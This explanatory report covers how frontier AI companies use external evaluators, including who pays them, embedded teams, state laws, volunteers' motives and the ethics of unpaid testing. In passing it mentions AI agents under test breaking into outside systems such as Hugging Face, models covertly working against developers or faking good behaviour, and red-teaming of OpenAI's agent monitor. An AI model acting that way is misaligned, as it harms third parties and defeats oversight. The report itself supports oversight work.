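# Recruiting and retaining volunteer external evaluators for AI safety audits

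## Who evaluates frontier AI from outside, and who pays them

Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test these models themselves before release, and also let some outsiders test them or check the companies' published safety claims. OpenAI has done this since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One reason the company gives is to guard against self-confirmation, because the people who built a system are unlikely to notice problems they never thought to look for.

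Outside evaluation of frontier AI is still mostly voluntary in the United States. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that a company either opts in to an evaluation or commissions and pays for one. In both cases, they argue, the company controls the terms. Outside testers range from salaried people with desks in the company's offices to people who test a public chatbot in the evening and email what they find. People call both groups independent, and sometimes call both unpaid, so these terms need defining first.

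### The terms

An *external evaluator* is a person or organisation outside an AI company that tests its systems or reviews its safety claims. In October 2026, for example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A *volunteer evaluator* is an individual whom nobody pays for such work. One example would be a chemist who spends a weekend checking whether a public chatbot will give dangerous synthesis advice and sends the company her notes. She is still a volunteer if a university pays her salary, as long as nobody pays her for the evaluation itself, though some cases will be hard to classify.

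An *audit* assesses a system or a company's safety practices against stated claims or criteria and ends in a reported finding. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, did work of this kind when it examined the section on automated research in the same Anthropic report. It published its review, one of several in METR's *Updates*, on 5 November 2026.

People use the word "audit" loosely, though. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people to stop saying that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described that early work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and said it had not provided meaningful oversight. Plenty of outside testing still looks more like those pilots than like an audit.

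*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its flaws before others do. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its own AI agents. It said they found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI distinguishes red teaming from what it calls subject-matter expert probing, in which, for example, biologists try their own scenarios on a model and score how much its answers would help a novice.

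A *bug bounty* is a programme, open to anyone or by invitation, that pays for each valid flaw reported. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered bounties for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that bypass a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. An *embedded evaluator* is an external evaluator who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. The clearest example is the team of six METR employees who moved into Anthropic in October 2026.

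### Four arrangements behind two words

Some evaluators are unpaid in the most literal sense, as individuals whom nobody pays. OpenAI's 2023 call for red teamers also invited the public to write tests of AI behaviour and contribute them to Evals, the company's open-source collection. The chemist above is another unpaid evaluator, and she needs no contract or permission because she works on a product that anyone can use.

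METR also takes no money from the companies it assesses, but its staff are paid. It is an *uncompensated organisation*, an evaluator that charges those companies no fee and funds its salaries through donors or grants. It says of its risk assessments that METR "does not accept compensation for this work." Donations fund nearly all of METR's work. The donors it lists include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. A small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months.

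METR is a poor precedent for asking individuals to work for nothing, because its researchers are paid. Its rule concerns where the money comes from. The rule gives METR some independence from the company it is assessing, but that independence is limited. Of the 22 assessments METR lists on its site, 19 were partnerships with a developer. The three without company involvement all concern the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose models anyone can download.

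Companies run bounties as paid programmes, but they pay only the testers who find a valid flaw. Someone who spends two weeks looking and finds none has done two weeks of unpaid red teaming, which the company's accounts will not show.

Some outside researchers receive credits or model access instead of money. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers credits to run its models, which they would otherwise have to buy. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply to test the company's next frontier models before release, either by building new evaluations or by giving controlled demonstrations of how a model might cause serious harm. The call, which closed on 10 January 2025, mentioned no payment. Early access is valuable to researchers who want to publish on a new model, but it doesn't cover their living expenses.

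OpenAI and METR classify free model use differently. OpenAI says that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. The compensation can be direct payment or subsidised model use through API credits (an API lets programs send requests to a model). METR reports receiving significant free tokens, the units in which companies meter that use, from the developers it assesses, but says that it has accepted no funding from AI companies. It thus treats the tokens as a working condition rather than as compensation. Both descriptions are accurate under the organisations' own definitions, so anyone who runs or judges a programme would do better to ask what evaluators receive, and from whom, than whether they are paid.

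The Red Teaming Network, a well-known scheme that OpenAI (2023) opened to individual experts in fields from chemistry to child safety, fits none of the four. OpenAI said that it would pay every member for time on a project, so they were not volunteers, though they could give as little as five hours a year and did not need any background in AI. Work in the network falls under an NDA and may stay confidential indefinitely, although OpenAI has published many red-teaming findings.

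### Inside the companies in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside computer systems, most notoriously those of the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but what happened next was quite different at each company.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic staff may talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents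 and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories it set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions Anthropic sets for evaluators: the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong (a model might be faking good behaviour, for example), financial and operational independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that evaluators may not hold shares in Anthropic. It also reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of METR's embedded team.

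Anthropic gives external evaluators one of three tiers of access. Those on the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrowly scoped reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may contest in public. Only the top tier gives employee-level access, and METR is so far the only evaluator on it. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Kalkar and colleagues cite the Accenture partnership as a case of a company commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. Anthropic asks its evaluators to be independent, but its financial relationships with them evidently differ quite a bit.

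Readers may be unable to check an evaluator's work even when the company has no veto over it. In its review of 5 November, carried out separately from the embedded team, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. He also conceded that the company had redacted a lot, and that this made METR's work harder for others to verify.

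OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the division of labour:

- Apollo Research asks whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR looks at misbehaviour and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a phase of training in which a model learns from rewards).
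- Transluce examines OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps.
- Goodfire analyses the internals of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the best documented. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six Apollo researchers work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo cannot publish anything that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also picks which employees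 Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

This is clearly less than an employee's access, and critics said so at once. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that Transluce may see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and that OpenAI itself described METR's assessment as narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was glad the assessments were happening and thought the four evaluators were good choices. But he too judged that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, which seems fair on the terms as reported.

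An evaluator's publication rights can change quickly. As recently as June 2026, METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up before publication. The table compares these programmes.

| Programme | Who does the work | Who pays them | What they receive | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network (2023) | Individual experts | OpenAI | Pay for time on projects | OpenAI; members work under NDAs |
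| OpenAI early-access call (December 2024) | Individual safety and security researchers | Nobody, on the terms announced | Access to unreleased models | The call gave no terms |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers | Nobody pays a fee | Credits for model use | OpenAI's 2023 description gave no terms |
| OpenAI and Anthropic jailbreak bounties | Individuals and small teams | The company, on success only | Cash for a valid flaw, otherwise nothing | Depends on each bounty's rules |
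| OpenAI third-party assessments (terms of November 2025) | Specialist organisations | OpenAI, unless the assessor declines | Direct payment, API credits or both | The assessor, once OpenAI approves |
| METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR staff | METR's donors | Salaries; model access from OpenAI | METR, once OpenAI approved |
| METR inside Anthropic (October 2026) | Six METR staff | METR's donors | Salaries; office, hardware and near-employee access from Anthropic | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
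| Apollo Research inside OpenAI (November 2026) | Six Apollo staff | OpenAI's general policy is to offer pay | Four months of agreed access | Apollo, subject to redactions and attestation |

### The laws on auditors

Several American states have begun to write rules for external AI evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues survey the legislation as it stood in October 2026. Illinois has gone furthest. Its SB 315, law since July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent third-party audits of catastrophic risks from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies. The financial independence requirement matters a great deal for who does the audits, because ordinary auditors are paid by their clients. Donor-funded evaluators such as METR take no fee from the companies they evaluate, but there are few of them, and they could hardly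 cover every large developer every year.

California passed two laws on AI evaluation in September 2026, but neither requires AI companies to hire evaluators. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise, independence and documented methods for evaluating AI. AB 1405 sets up a registry in which AI auditors must enrol by 2029. A programme that uses volunteers in California should check early whether the registry's definition of an auditor covers unpaid evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise in November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies that build the most powerful systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

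Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay mandatory fees into a common fund, and that a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluators, so that no company picks its own. The same worry about conflicts of interest has long existed in credit rating. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled money. If lawmakers adopted the proposal, donor-funded evaluation would start to look like a temporary arrangement.

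The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the European AI Office. Under Article 69, member states that call on the experts may be charged fees, but this does not show whether the experts themselves are paid. It would be premature to count them as volunteers without checking the panel's terms of appointment.

### Where the unpaid individuals are

Wholly unpaid individuals do a small share of frontier audits, judging by who gets named as an evaluator and on what terms, though nobody seems to have measured the share. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, OpenAI named its outside testers as the American and British government institutes and independent labs such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, all of which have staff. OpenAI offers to pay its third-party assessors and the members of its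 red-teaming network. The embedded teams also come from established organisations. This evidence could leave out some unpaid people, such as collaborators whose work appears under an institution's name, but the share would still be small unless it left out a great many.

Unpaid individuals mostly work with less access to the companies' confidential information. They test models that are already public, write open-source evaluations, read and challenge the risk reports that companies publish, enter bounties without winning, or answer calls like the one in December 2024. Confidentiality is part of the reason. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat an unreleased model's outputs and the assessor's own work on it as confidential, and they require written approval for publication. They exempt noncommercial research on versions that OpenAI has released to everyone. A volunteer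 who signed similar terms for a pre-release test could end up with no fee and no right to publish her work, whereas she could freely publish research on a public model.

The cost of computing is another obstacle. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, the company wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by retraining it. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to run that experiment, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside reviewers, including METR, over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It then recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. Of all the work in this section, this kind of methodology review is most like refereeing for a scientific journal, which academics have long done for free. It is probably the part of a frontier audit that an unpaid individual could most easily take on.

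## Why people volunteer to test AI systems

Researchers have asked people why they attack chatbots in their spare time, build collections of attack prompts, or hunt software bugs for money. Nobody seems to have asked unpaid reviewers why they review an AI company's methods or risk reports. A programme that wants such reviewers has to infer their motives from the other groups, whose answers were rather different from one another.

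### What people who attack language models say

The closest evidence comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). In December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researchers interviewed 28 people who spent time trying to make language models misbehave. They first approached the people who posted most about this online, then asked each person they interviewed to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm.

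Most of the 28 people attacked models in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. One described wondering whether a model would do a particular thing, then spending an unplanned hour or two on trial and error. More than half did it simply for fun, and one answered, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!"

Concern about harm was less common. Between seven and thirteen interviewees (the paper's definition of "many") worried about what might happen if nobody attacked these models openly. One wanted the public to see how quickly the systems break down against a clever opponent, so that nobody would believe OpenAI's chief executive had AI under control. A similar number of interviewees mentioned social credit, such as adding something useful to a discussion or writing a post that spread widely. A few had professional reasons. One hoped somebody would hire him to attack models, and another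 feared falling behind in his own field, natural language processing.

These counts are rough because Inie and colleagues deliberately avoided counting. They wanted to identify the motives that exist, and thought a motive held by one person was as worth recording as one held by twenty. So the study is good evidence that all these motives are real, but weaker evidence about which is most common. It also dates from a few weeks when chatbots were a novelty, and 24 of the 28 interviewees were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to talk. They suggest that open-ended tinkering may appeal to fewer women, but offer this only as a hypothesis. A programme that advertises red teaming as play could end up with a similar imbalance.

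For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed a more academic group of 22 people who create or reuse datasets of attack prompts. Fifteen were PhD students. The researchers also invited 16 people from industry, but only three accepted.

The interviewees gave four kinds of motive. Some had watched ordinary users get round a chatbot's safeguards and wanted to study what they saw; one, for example, had come across Reddit users sharing detailed chatbot answers about robbery. Others wanted to fill a technical gap with methods from their own field. A third motive came from institutions. One interviewee was checking models against the requirements of the EU's AI Act, and another had started with a red-teaming competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Several cared most about what happens after an attack succeeds and wanted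 to find ways to fix the flaw.

Fun is not among the four, perhaps because red teaming was these people's research and, for most of them, part of earning a degree. The study therefore can't show what they would do for nothing. It does suggest which tasks would bore them. One interviewee with a background in machine learning said he didn't much like rewriting prompts because he thought it contributed little technically. A programme that asks someone like him to reword prompts every weekend will probably lose him, but it might keep him by letting him improve the test itself.

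*WeAudit* (2025), a study of a platform where ordinary users audit generative AI together, found that a sense of community and identity also did a good deal to motivate them. The study cautions against relying on such motives alone.

### What bug hunters rate highest

Money is a much bigger motive for people who look for security flaws under bug bounties. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) ran three linked studies. They asked 56 hunters to list every benefit of bounty work they could think of, asked 159 to rate how important each benefit was, and interviewed 24 about their reasons.

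The ratings ran from "not at all important" to "extremely important". Averaging them would assume that each step on the scale is the same size, which is doubtful. Akgul and colleagues instead looked only at which of two benefits a hunter rated higher. A statistical model then turned all those comparisons into a score for each benefit, called its worth. To estimate how often hunters prefer one benefit to another, divide its worth by the sum of the two. For money against reputation:

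0.191 ÷ (0.191 + 0.048) ≈ 0.80

Under the model, a hunter would rank money above reputation about 80% of the time, but above learning only about 53% of the time, which is close to a tie.

| Benefit of bug hunting | Hunters who listed it unprompted (of 56) | Worth, from the ratings of 159 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 42 | 0.191 |
| Learning | 32 | 0.170 |
| Enjoyment | 20 | 0.140 |
| Protection from legal action | 4 | 0.118 |
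| Flexible hours and place | 16 | 0.095 |
| Career | 11 | 0.091 |
| Community | 3 | 0.071 |
| Altruism | 5 | 0.062 |
| Reputation | 14 | 0.048 |
| Non-monetary rewards | 4 | 0.013 |

Non-monetary rewards, such as merchandise, hardware and subscriptions, ranked last. This suggests that free model use alone may not attract testers. Unlike merchandise, however, free use may be necessary for an evaluator to do the work.

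The low score for reputation surprised Akgul and colleagues, because earlier researchers had guessed that it might matter as much as money. Their interviews suggest that hunters value reputation partly for its practical benefits. Five interviewees said that a good reputation earns invitations to private bounties, and nine said that companies don't take hunters seriously without one. A hunter who cares little about fame may therefore still want a record of her work. Ratings like these can't show whether recognition changes how much people do, but the experiments on awards can test it.

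### Why the answers differ

Much of the difference probably comes from who was in each study. Inie and colleagues looked for people who were already playing with chatbots in public, at a time when formal red teams for language models barely existed. Akgul and colleagues found most of their 159 raters by messaging 586 bug hunters who had a recent public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, the two largest bounty platforms. Inie's interviewees were therefore unlikely to include people who tested systems only for money, and people who hated chasing payments would have left the bounty platforms before Akgul's survey arrived.

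The benefits people report also depend on how researchers ask. Only four of 56 hunters included legal protection when they listed benefits, but it ranked fourth in a second survey that named the benefits and asked people to rate them. Fourteen hunters listed reputation and only five listed altruism, yet people in the second survey rated altruism slightly higher. People may be reluctant to admit that they want recognition. But the two surveys had few participants in common, so the change of sample could also explain the reversal.

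Bounty records offer some check on what hunters say motivates them. Earlier studies of these records, which Akgul and colleagues summarise, found that hunters' choice of programme was associated with the payment they could expect. This supports the high rating for money.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a hacking contest between AI agents and humans that offers a little evidence about publicity as a motive. The organisers invited nine start-ups that work on AI hacking, expecting them to welcome the chance to advertise how many humans their agents had beaten. None accepted, and most didn't reply. Three individuals and one start-up then came forward without an invitation. Companies are a poor stand-in for volunteers, and the organisers offered a bounty, so the individuals may have come for the money. Still, the organisers misjudged what would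 draw people, and a programme that assumes it knows its volunteers' motives could easily do the same.

The two groups are also more alike than the headline findings suggest. Based on the worth scores, bug hunters rate enjoyment above altruism about 69% of the time, and Inie's interviewees likewise put curiosity and fun ahead of worry about harm. Both groups want to learn. If a programme can't pay, learning and enjoyment are the highest-ranked benefits left on the hunters' list. But some hunters would leave if they weren't paid, and those who stayed might rank the other benefits differently. Eight of the 24 interviewees said other motives mattered more to them than payment.

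One person can also have several motives, and these can change over time. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* describes Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard. He began entering challenges run by Gray Swan, a start-up whose online arena lets people attack AI models, because he found it funny when the models failed. He later came to think that the testing was important. In almost a year he entered more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, or less than $10 for each. Money was probably a minor motive for an engineer on a good salary, but nobody knows whether he would have entered as many without pay. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) warns that badly designed rewards could weaken the motives that auditors already have, an effect known as crowding out.

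AI has meanwhile changed the activity itself. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) includes interviews with three people involved in capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve hacking puzzles. A national-team-level player said that a contest should first of all be about learning, and that AI agents ruin it. A challenge designer said that senior players had told organisers they wouldn't compete unless AI was banned. Three interviews about a related hobby can't show what AI evaluators now want. But the people Inie interviewed enjoyed outwitting a model by hand, and a volunteer may get much less pleasure from supervising an agent that does it for her.

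### Six functions that volunteering can serve

Psychologists have a more systematic way of sorting motives, developed for volunteering in general. *Understanding and Assessing the Motivations of Volunteers* (Clary, Snyder and colleagues, 1998) presents the Volunteer Functions Inventory, a questionnaire of 30 statements, five for each of six functions that volunteering might serve in a person's life. People rate each statement from 1 to 7 according to how important or accurate it is for them. The inventory is based on the idea that two people may do the same work for different reasons, and that one person may have several reasons at once (Clary and Snyder, *The Functional Approach to Volunteers' Motivations*).

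The table pairs each function with a reason an AI evaluator might have. These pairings are inferences, because Clary and colleagues did not test the inventory on AI evaluators. The adult scores are averages for 467 volunteers at five organisations in Minneapolis and St Paul, whose work included disaster relief and helping the families of cancer patients. The student scores come from 535 undergraduates, about 40% of whom had never volunteered.

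| Function | What the statements ask about | An AI evaluator's likely reason | Adults | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Concern for others or for a cause | Worry that a model could help someone build a weapon, or harm a vulnerable user | 5.82 | 5.37 |
| Understanding | Learning by direct experience | To see how an unreleased model behaves, or learn to design tests | 4.91 | 5.13 |
| Enhancement | Feeling needed, important or better about oneself | The satisfaction of finding a flaw that the company's own staff missed | 4.27 | 4.64 |
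| Career | Contacts, a better CV, a way into a job | To enter AI safety work, or have a finding to show an employer | 2.74 | 4.54 |
| Protective | Relief from guilt, loneliness or personal troubles | To ease unease about making a living from AI | 2.61 | 3.25 |
| Social | Friends who volunteer or think well of it | Friends or colleagues who already test models | 2.59 | 2.95 |

Career mattered far more to the students than to the adults, whose average age was about 41. People trying to enter AI safety are presumably more like the students, so a programme that recruits from graduate schools should expect strong career motives. *Understanding Motivations to Volunteer* (Stukas and Wilson, 2022), a review for Volunteering Australia, reports that career and understanding motives weaken with age while social motives grow stronger. A retired chemist and a doctoral student may therefore volunteer for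 the same test for different reasons.

Early access to an unreleased model, such as the access OpenAI offered in December 2024, can help volunteers learn or advance their careers. Under an NDA, it mostly helps them learn, because they may have no published results to show an employer.

The inventory has an obvious gap for this purpose because none of its 30 statements is about enjoying the task itself. Fun was perhaps the most common motive in Inie's interviews, and enjoyment ranked third among the bug hunters' motives. Stukas, who helped build the inventory, and Wilson acknowledge that it covers general motives and that particular activities may need other tools. A programme that used it with AI evaluators would have to add its own statements about curiosity and fun.

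### Do volunteers stay when the work serves their motive?

This approach implies that volunteers stay longer when the task satisfies their reasons for volunteering. Clary and colleagues tested parts of this claim in three studies but did not record which volunteers stayed.

The research began with recruitment. Fifty-nine students filled in the inventory and then rated six brochures, each advertising volunteering by appealing to a single function. Students who scored higher on a function found the matching brochure more persuasive in five of the six cases. Nothing predicted who would like the social brochure. The result supports tailored advertisements, but it covers only how students rated brochures, not whether they went on to volunteer.

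The next study followed 61 hospital volunteers with an average age of 70. About 16 weeks after they filled in the inventory, the researchers asked what they had got out of the work and how satisfied they were. Volunteers who had wanted a certain kind of benefit and received plenty of it were more satisfied than the rest. This effect was statistically clear for values and enhancement, and marginal for understanding and social motives. There was no clear effect for protective or career motives, and hardly any of these volunteers still cared about a career.

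The largest study had 369 business students, whose course required 40 hours of community service. For all six functions, students who had received the benefits they wanted expressed stronger intentions to volunteer again, both in the next semester and up to five years later. But the service was compulsory, and students' intentions at the end of a course are weak evidence of whether they will still be volunteering five years later.

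The studies' test for matching also has a problem. They compared people who wanted a benefit and got it with everyone else, including people who got little out of the work. That comparison could be positive even if the benefit pleased everyone equally, and the published averages suggest this explains a good part of the result. Hospital volunteers who learned a lot scored 39.8 out of 42 for satisfaction whether or not learning had been important to them. Among the business students who gained a sense of accomplishment, long-term intentions were almost the same for those with a strong enhancement motive (4.86 out of 7) as for those with a weak one (4.81).

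Matching what volunteers get from the work to what they wanted does seem to matter in some cases. Students who had wanted to learn and did learn scored 3.67 for their intention to volunteer the next semester, while the other three groups scored between 2.75 and 2.95. But whether people get anything worthwhile from the work looks at least as important as whether they get what they came for.

Stukas and Wilson are sympathetic to the approach but add further reasons for caution. Volunteers see the same task differently, so research has not produced a reliable list of which tasks serve which motives. A volunteer may also leave because the work served her well, for example once she has learned what she wanted to learn or found a job. Stukas and Wilson report that people with self-oriented motives, including career, tend to persist less than people with motives directed at others. They don't regard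 this as a failure, because the goal is not to keep volunteers for as long as possible.

None of this evidence comes from AI evaluation, and the effects may be larger or smaller there than in hospital wards and student placements. The general lesson probably still applies, because it depends on little more than people preferring work that gives them something. A programme could first make sure that every assignment teaches the evaluator something, then match tasks to individual motives where that is easy. It should also expect some of its best early-career volunteers to leave within a year or two.

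### Questions to ask applicants

Many applicants would find a 30-item questionnaire tiresome, and "Why do you want to do this?" invites a flattering answer. It is probably better to ask about past behaviour and to make applicants choose between attractive options. These questions draw on the studies above, though nobody has tested them on AI evaluators:

- When did you last test a system or check someone's work without anyone asking you to, and what kept you at it?
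- What would you like to be able to do, or to show an employer, in a year's time?
- Would you rather spend three weeks with an unreleased model and never write about it, or test a public model and publish the result under your own name?
- Would you rather find a new flaw or work out how to fix a known one?
- If nobody outside the programme could ever know that you took part, would you still do it?
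- What made you give up the last voluntary work that you left?

The choice between the unreleased and the public model helps separate people who want to learn from people who need a publication. The question about fixing flaws identifies those who, like several interviewees in the 2026 study, care most about seeing them fixed. The last question may bring up problems that have little to do with motive. For example, bug hunters' biggest complaint was that companies replied slowly or not at all.

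A programme should ask a volunteer about her reasons again after the first assignment, and also ask what she got from it. If her reasons have changed, Stukas and Wilson suggest moving her to a role that fits the new ones. If no such role exists, they think it may be best for her to move on to another organisation.

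## Deciding whether to ask for unpaid work, and what small payments do

Anyone who runs an evaluation programme has to decide whether its evaluators should be paid and who should pay them. Evaluators can work for nothing, accept a token sum such as a $100 gift card, or receive a proper fee, either from the AI company or from another source such as a charity or a common fund. Under some conditions, a token sum may get less work out of people than paying nothing would.

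### Why an evaluator might refuse company money

The usual argument against company money is that an evaluator who hopes for the company's next contract has a reason to be lenient on this one. Kalkar and colleagues describe how this worked in credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get a AAA rating from one agency could go to another, and securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. An evaluator can be lenient without lying, for example by choosing a gentler word for a borderline result or dropping a test that she knows the company dislikes.

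In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They add that research on financial auditing finds a systematic bias towards management's view when auditors have incentives like these. AI evaluators have far fewer detailed standards to work from than financial auditors do, so they have more room for judgement and probably for leniency too.

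But refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent of the company. METR doesn't charge developers, yet it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. A company that dislikes such an evaluator's report has no contract to cancel, but it can offer less time or fewer documents for the next evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have withheld details of their models from outside evaluators and set them very short deadlines.

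Past or future employment can also tie assessors to a company. Koivula and Tlaie worry about assessors who later join a company they have assessed, and about former employees who hold shares they can't yet sell. The prospect of a job may influence volunteers more than paid consultants. A doctoral student who tests a model for free in the hope of a job has more to lose from a harsh report than a consultant with ten other clients. The earlier findings on motives suggest that many young volunteers will have such hopes, so a programme that recruits them with talk of careers also brings in conflicts of interest.

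AI safety is a small field in which evaluators and company staff often know each other, and an evaluator who spends months in a company's office will probably make friends there. Kalkar and colleagues would bar an evaluator from a case if someone in her immediate family holds shares in the company, but a similar rule about friendships with its staff is hard to imagine. Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating assessors who work with a single company after a set period, to limit commercial dependence. Rotation would presumably limit friendships too.

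Refusing company money therefore matters most when outsiders will rely on the result. If a company just wants help finding flaws before a launch, a fee does little damage, because a lenient tester mostly harms the company that hired her. Even when the company shouldn't pay, payment from someone else may still be appropriate.

### When unpaid testing becomes exploitation

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, posted a working connection to it on Hugging Face that anybody could use. They called themselves "early testers, red teamers, and creative partners", according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). In an open letter, they complained that a company worth $150 billion had asked hundreds of artists to find errors and give feedback without fair pay. They wrote that the only reward was a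 competition in which OpenAI would show selected films, and objected that OpenAI wanted to approve every video before they could share it.

The artists had joined willingly and weren't opposed to AI art, but they complained that the programme had turned out to be mostly publicity. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said taking part was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. The spokesperson added that the company had been excited to give artists free access and would keep supporting them through grants and events. OpenAI suspended access to Sora while it investigated the leak.

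This reply addresses compulsion, but the artists mainly objected to an unequal exchange. People can freely accept a deal and later decide it was unfair, especially once they see how much the other side gains. The protest doesn't show what the other testers thought, and the protesters were artists trying out a creative tool, not safety auditors. Still, an AI safety programme could easily have the same features: no wage, company control over what testers publish, and good publicity for the company. A tester with access to an unreleased model could also do some damage if she feels used.

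Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that AI companies get help from experts without hiring them, and compensate them in "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars." All four work at Microsoft Research, and they draw on their earlier studies rather than new data. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, tried to make leading language models produce harmful content. The organisers had made this easy enough for children who couldn't program.

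Gillespie and colleagues think the event showed that organisers can bring together a wider range of people than most companies have on their red teams. But they warn that asking people from marginalised groups to explain their own marginalisation, so that a company can improve its product, easily becomes exploitative. They also say that volunteer events take a lot of organising, have no obvious way to grow, and produce useful results only if the companies choose to act on them. Volunteers also depend on whatever support the organisers provide, which matters because some of the material can cause lasting distress.

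Still, not all unpaid testing is exploitative. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked chatbots for fun, and it is hard to see how they were wronged. A reasonable test is who decides what the volunteer does. Testing is close to a hobby if she picks the topic and the time and can stop whenever she likes, but it is close to an unpaid job if a company sets her tasks and deadlines and forbids her to talk about them.

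Unpaid work also narrows the pool of evaluators to people who can afford it. A professor on a salary may treat a day of testing as part of her job, but a freelance interpreter who knows how people get round a chatbot's safeguards in Swahili would lose a day's income. Journal refereeing offers some indirect evidence. In *When peer review drags on*, Felisi, Vecchio and Odone (2026) write that the decline in secure academic jobs has left researchers with less time to review for free and less willing to do it, and that in biomedicine an estimated 20% of researchers do up to 90% of the reviews. The same pressure probably applies to AI evaluation, where many potential volunteers are students or on short contracts.

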